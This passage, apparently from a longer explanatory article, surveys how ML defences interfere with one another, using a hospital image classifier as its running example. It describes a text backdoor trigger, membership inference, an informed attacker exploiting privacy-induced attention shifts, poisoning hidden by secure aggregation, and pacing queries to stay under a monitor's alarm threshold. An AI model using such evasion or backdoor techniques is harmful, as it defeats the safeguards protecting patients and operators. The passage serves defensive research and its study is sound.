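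One of the conflicts that DEF\CON misses matters for the hospitals. Pruning an adversarially trained model cut its robust accuracy from 76.6 to 46.0 percent on clothing images and from 37.4 percent to zero on faces. Changing the settings did not prevent this. DEF\CON misses the conflict because it checks whether one defence overwrites another only when both act at the same stage, and pruning comes after training. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the parameters that store a backdoor overlap with those that provide robustness.

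Meanwhile, ordinary accuracy rose from 86.9 to 90.4 percent on clothing and from 73.4 to 80.3 percent on faces, close to the level of models with no defence. A hospital that pruned its classifier to remove the blue-dot backdoor, and then checked only ordinary accuracy, would think the repair had improved the classifier, even though it might have made the fraudster's other attacks easier.

### Watermarks that other defences erase

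Backdoor removal methods such as fine-tuning and pruning can also remove a model's watermark. Duddu and colleagues watermarked a clothing classifier using a small white patch, and the model gave the owner's chosen answer for 99.9 percent of images with the patch. After they fine-tuned it on clean data, the figure fell to 10.2 percent, about what guessing among ten classes would give. For a model trained on faces, pruning reduced the figure from 100 percent to zero.

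Adversarial training is less predictable. Szyller and Asokan found that it suppressed watermarks, but attackers' patches and stickers sometimes survived it in experiments by Gao's and Weng's teams. The fixed "yes" in DEF\CON's third question is therefore too simple, because the outcome depends on whether the changes used in training can damage the mark. Duddu and colleagues cite work by Thakkar and colleagues that avoids this damage by building the watermark from adversarial examples with larger changes than the model trains against. If the hospitals train at 8/255, their watermark images would need larger changes.

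Private training also tends to erase backdoor watermarks, because it limits the influence of unusual records. Szyller and Asokan found an exception in radioactive data, which marks a dataset by slightly altering its images. According to Duddu and colleagues, those images resemble the rest of the data too closely for private training to suppress them. DEF\CON was wrong about only this pair among the eight with known results.

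The same problem can arise with text. Waheed and colleagues tested ONION, a filter that deletes words that a language model scores as out of place. With 67 poisoned film reviews, ONION cut the success rate of the "cf" backdoor from 98.3 to 8.0 percent and removed the trigger from every text that contained it. If an owner chose a rare word as a watermark and then ran ONION over the training data, the model would probably never learn the watermark.

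An owner can avoid these conflicts by watermarking the answers instead of the training data. The interface deliberately gives wrong answers to a small share of queries, and a rival's copy trained on those answers learns the same mistakes. In experiments by Duddu and colleagues, this worked alongside adversarial training without lowering robust accuracy. But they altered 0.2 percent of the answers, which at the hospitals' interface would mean 200 deliberately wrong diagnoses a day, and patients may find that unacceptable.

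### Adversarial training and membership inference

An adversarially trained model often resists small changes to the photographs it trained on better than small changes to new ones, and an attacker can measure the difference.

Suppose the hospitals' classifier gives the right diagnosis with 99 percent confidence for a patient's photograph and 97 percent for a stranger's. The losses are 0.01 and 0.03, so an employer with a threshold of 0.1 would label both people patients. The employer then alters both photographs slightly. If the confidence falls to 95 percent for the patient and 60 percent for the stranger, the losses are 0.05 and 0.51, and the employer can now tell them apart with the same threshold.

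Song, Shokri and Mittal demonstrated the effect in 2019 and designed membership tests that use altered inputs in this way. They measured an attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and found that defences against adversarial examples raised it by a factor of up to 4.5. For instance, a test that correctly flags 30 percent of patients and wrongly flags 20 percent of other people has an advantage of 10 points. Increasing that by a factor of 4.5 would give 45 points, for example if the test flagged 65 percent of patients at the same false-positive rate.

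That factor was the worst case, and exposure depends heavily on how closely a model fits its training data. Waheed and colleagues had to deliberately overfit a network to reproduce a membership attack. The network classified 94 percent of its training images correctly but only 77 percent of new ones. Even so, their stronger attack identified only 2.7 percent of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Their well-trained classifier of celebrity faces was not vulnerable.

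Adversarial training does not seem to increase every kind of leak. Waheed and colleagues also tested attribute inference, in which an attacker works out a hidden fact about a person, such as race or sex. On census data, adversarial training raised the attacker's accuracy by only about two percentage points, which they consider insignificant. On photographs of faces, the attacker's accuracy rose from 66.8 to 72.4 percent for race at one setting, but fell slightly for sex. The hospitals would learn more from running membership tests on their own classifier, before and after adversarial training, than from these averages.

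### Private training and robustness

The obvious remedy is to add differential privacy, but the noise in private training can make a model easier to fool. A linear classifier shows why. It computes a score w · x + b from an input x, and the smallest ℓ₂ change that alters its decision is

distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose a photograph has a score of 5 and the useful part of the weights w has length 1, so the distance is 5. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with its own weight. If private training leaves random noise of about 0.01 in each weight, the noise has a length of about 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9, and the total length of w becomes √(1 + 3.9²) ≈ 4. If the score stays at 5, the distance falls to about 1.25. The noise has made the classifier sensitive to thousands of details unrelated to the diagnosis, and the fraudster can use all of them.

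In *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model*, Sardar, Islam and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models that classify written-out records. One task was to predict from hospital records whether a patient would die in hospital. They measured the models' attention, which is the weight a model gives each part of a record when it forms an answer. Private training shifted attention away from informative fields, such as diagnosis codes and laboratory results, towards fields such as insurance type. Models with a larger shift were easier to fool.

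This correlation does not prove that the shift causes the weakness, since more noise could produce both. But an attacker can exploit the shift. Sardar and colleagues compared two attackers who changed uninformative fields to other plausible values. One chose fields at random, and the other started with the fields that had gained the most attention. On the hospital records, the informed attacker needed an average of 241 queries to change a prediction, while the random attacker needed 431. On census records, the averages were 182 and 356.

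They recommend an ε between 5 and 10, where their models keep most of their accuracy. On the census data, one model scored 84.2 percent at ε = 10, compared with 87.5 percent without privacy. Accuracy is a poor guide for the hospital records, because only 11.5 percent of the patients died. A program that always predicted survival would be right 88.5 percent of the time, and the same model without privacy scored only 88.8 percent. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed deaths and false alarms, fell from 0.665 without privacy to 0.595 at ε = 10 and 0.452 at ε = 1. At an ε near 10, patients also have almost no formal guarantee against membership inference.

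Private models can look robust when they are not. Sardar and colleagues cite work by Boenisch and colleagues showing that badly chosen settings for private training cause gradient masking, which can make gradient-based attacks fail even though the model is still vulnerable. To test a private model, the hospitals would therefore have to attack it by several methods, including some that use no gradients.

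Developers can also build the two defences together. Duddu and colleagues describe a method that trains on several noisy copies of each record and averages their gradients before clipping, so that the copies together count as one record in the privacy calculation. Other researchers start from a model trained on public data. Such methods improve the balance between privacy and robustness, but each suits only certain defences and models, and usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

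### Secure aggregation and poisoned updates

Many filters against poisoning compare the hospitals' updates and discard any that stand out. They cannot do this under secure aggregation, because the server sees only the total. In the earlier example, hospital B changed its update from 8 to 48, which raised the total from 15 to 55, and the server saw only the 55.

A proposed remedy is for each hospital to prove that its update lies within agreed bounds without revealing it. The hospital first sends a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: it hides a number but prevents the sender from changing it later. Suppose the limit is 15, the largest number with four binary digits. The hospital seals the digits b₀ to b₃ of its update and gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server of a statement without revealing anything else. The statement is that each digit satisfies

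b(1 − b) = 0

so that it must be 0 or 1, and that b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ equals the number in the envelope. An update of 8 has the digits 1000 and passes. An update of 48 needs six digits, so B cannot produce a valid proof. The server also has to check that the masked messages contain the same numbers as the envelopes, or B could seal an 8 and send a 48.

B can still send 15. The total then rises from 15 to 22, so the proof has cut the damage from 40 units to 7 without identifying B. A tighter limit would reduce the damage B can do but would also reject updates from honest hospitals whose patients are unusual. The proof covers each update separately, so it cannot replace a filter that detects updates pointing in a different direction from the rest.

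The proofs also need a lot of computation and traffic. For a model with ten million parameters of eight bits each, a hospital would have to prove statements about 80 million bits in every round. If each parameter had its own 32-byte commitment, a typical size, the commitments alone would take 320 MB, compared with 40 MB for an update with four bytes per parameter. Some designs check a few random combinations of parameters instead of every parameter, which saves work but leaves a small chance of missing a violation. Ten hospitals with good servers might handle the load more easily than a million phones.

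Alternatively, the server could add up updates in small groups and compare the totals. If the ten hospitals formed five pairs, an unusual total would narrow the search to two hospitals. However, a hospital that learned its pair's total could subtract its own update to recover its partner's. Smaller groups make detection easier but weaken privacy, because each total reveals more about the individual updates in it.

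### Storing queries to catch attackers

A monitor that checks for long searches has to store earlier queries. These queries are photographs of patients, and the differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover them.

The longer the hospitals keep queries, the longer a fraudster's search takes, but the more photographs they must hold. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when it holds 50 closely related queries, so a careful fraudster never sends more than 49 within the storage period. A search of 1,000 queries then takes 21 periods. That is three weeks if the hospitals keep queries for one day, and more than five years if they keep them for 90 days, but with the longer period they hold nine million photographs at a time instead of 100,000.

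Storing only a short list of numbers for each photograph reduces the harm if somebody steals the records, but some danger remains because the monitor works only if a slightly changed picture produces almost the same list. An employer who obtained the lists and had a photograph of a job applicant's mole could compute the photograph's list and look for a match. The store of queries would then allow a kind of membership inference against every patient whose clinic had used the service, however privately the classifier had been trained.

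Keeping only the photographs that set off an alarm would help investigators trace an attack. But at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the system would still store about 1,000 harmless photographs of patients a day.

If the clinic encrypts its queries, the hospitals can still run a detector under encryption, along with the classifier, and have it blank out the diagnosis when it flags a query. But the clinic holds the key, so the hospitals would never learn that a query had been flagged and could not suspend the account.

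### 700 combinations in Landseer

Researchers found most of these conflicts one pair at a time. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a system at Purdue University that runs many combinations automatically. Of the 35 published defences they started with, 11 had no public code and four worked only on tables of data. They got 14 of the remaining 20 to run and give consistent results, and built 11 into the system. They tested more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

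In the study, two defences conflict if adding one worsens any measured result by more than a set threshold. The table lists 11 of the 15 pairs that the study compared with earlier work. "Fingerprint" means the check for stolen copies that leaves the model unchanged, and "explanations" are estimates of how much each part of an image influenced the answer.

| Combination | Conflict? | Earlier work |
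|---|---|---|
| Watermark in training data, adversarial training | Yes | Agrees |
| Watermark in training data, pruning | Yes | Agrees |
| Adversarial training, pruning | Yes | Agrees |
| Adversarial training, privacy method at deployment | Yes | Agrees |
| Private training, cleaning of inputs | Yes | Agrees |
| Adversarial training, fingerprint | Yes | Divided |
| Adversarial training, explanations | Yes | Disagrees |
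| Private training, fingerprint | Yes | Disagrees |
| Private training, screening of training data | No | Agrees |
| Private training, pruning | No | Agrees |
| Pruning, fingerprint | No | Agrees |

All six pairs that included a defence against evasion conflicted. The other four pairs combined explanations with a watermark, private training, pruning or a fingerprint, and none of them conflicted.

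The disagreements may come from differences in method. Szyller and Asokan found that fingerprints still worked after adversarial training, but they used a different form of adversarial training and did not report whether robustness survived. For private training, they measured classification accuracy, whereas Sharma and colleagues measured how well a membership attack worked. Duddu and colleagues used a different explanation technique, datasets and models. A conclusion such as "adversarial training conflicts with fingerprints" therefore applies to particular versions of both defences.

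Whether a defence conflicts with another can depend on the stage at which it is applied. Pruning after training conflicted with adversarial training, but screening out unusual records before training improved both robustness and outlier detection. Adversarial training also conflicted with the fingerprint, while cleaning the inputs to a finished model did not.

The order of the defences also mattered. Screening the training data and adding a watermark both happen before training, and with no other defence they worked equally well in either order. But when Sharma and colleagues added adversarial training or pruning, results were generally better if screening came first. This is probably because a screen that runs second discards some of the watermark images as outliers, leaving enough for the watermark to work by itself but too few for it to survive another defence. The hospitals should therefore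 screen their photographs before adding their watermarks.

Some of the smaller effects may be noise. When Sharma and colleagues reproduced published results, they accepted differences of up to 3 percent as normal variation between runs, yet counted a change of 2 percent as interference. With over 700 combinations and several measures for each, some changes will reach 2 percent by chance. In one large combination, adding a fingerprint or explanations appeared to raise robust accuracy by more than 5 percent. Neither changes the model, so the gain probably reflects variation in training or testing.

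The privacy results are also hard to apply elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues trained with ε = 50, which allows one person's record to change the probability of a result by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Stronger privacy requires more noise, so pairs of defences that were compatible at ε = 50 might conflict at ε = 1.

Both studies used small images and older kinds of model. One used ResNet-20, which has roughly 270,000 parameters. Duddu and colleagues used a two-layer network for images of clothing and VGG16, which has roughly 15 million parameters, for images of faces 48 pixels wide. They left out input filters and screening of training data because other researchers had found these defences too weak. Neither study tested query monitoring. Conflicts involving the detection layer therefore remain mostly unmeasured, although detection depends more than the other layers on information that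 the privacy-preserving layer hides.

Finally, Sharma and colleagues assume that combining defences creates no new kinds of attack. The experiments by Sardar and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Private training, itself a defence, shifted the model's attention to certain fields, and their informed attacker worked nearly twice as fast by choosing those fields. A test that runs standard attacks against each combination would miss this kind of attack and could report two defences as compatible when one helps attackers get past the other.
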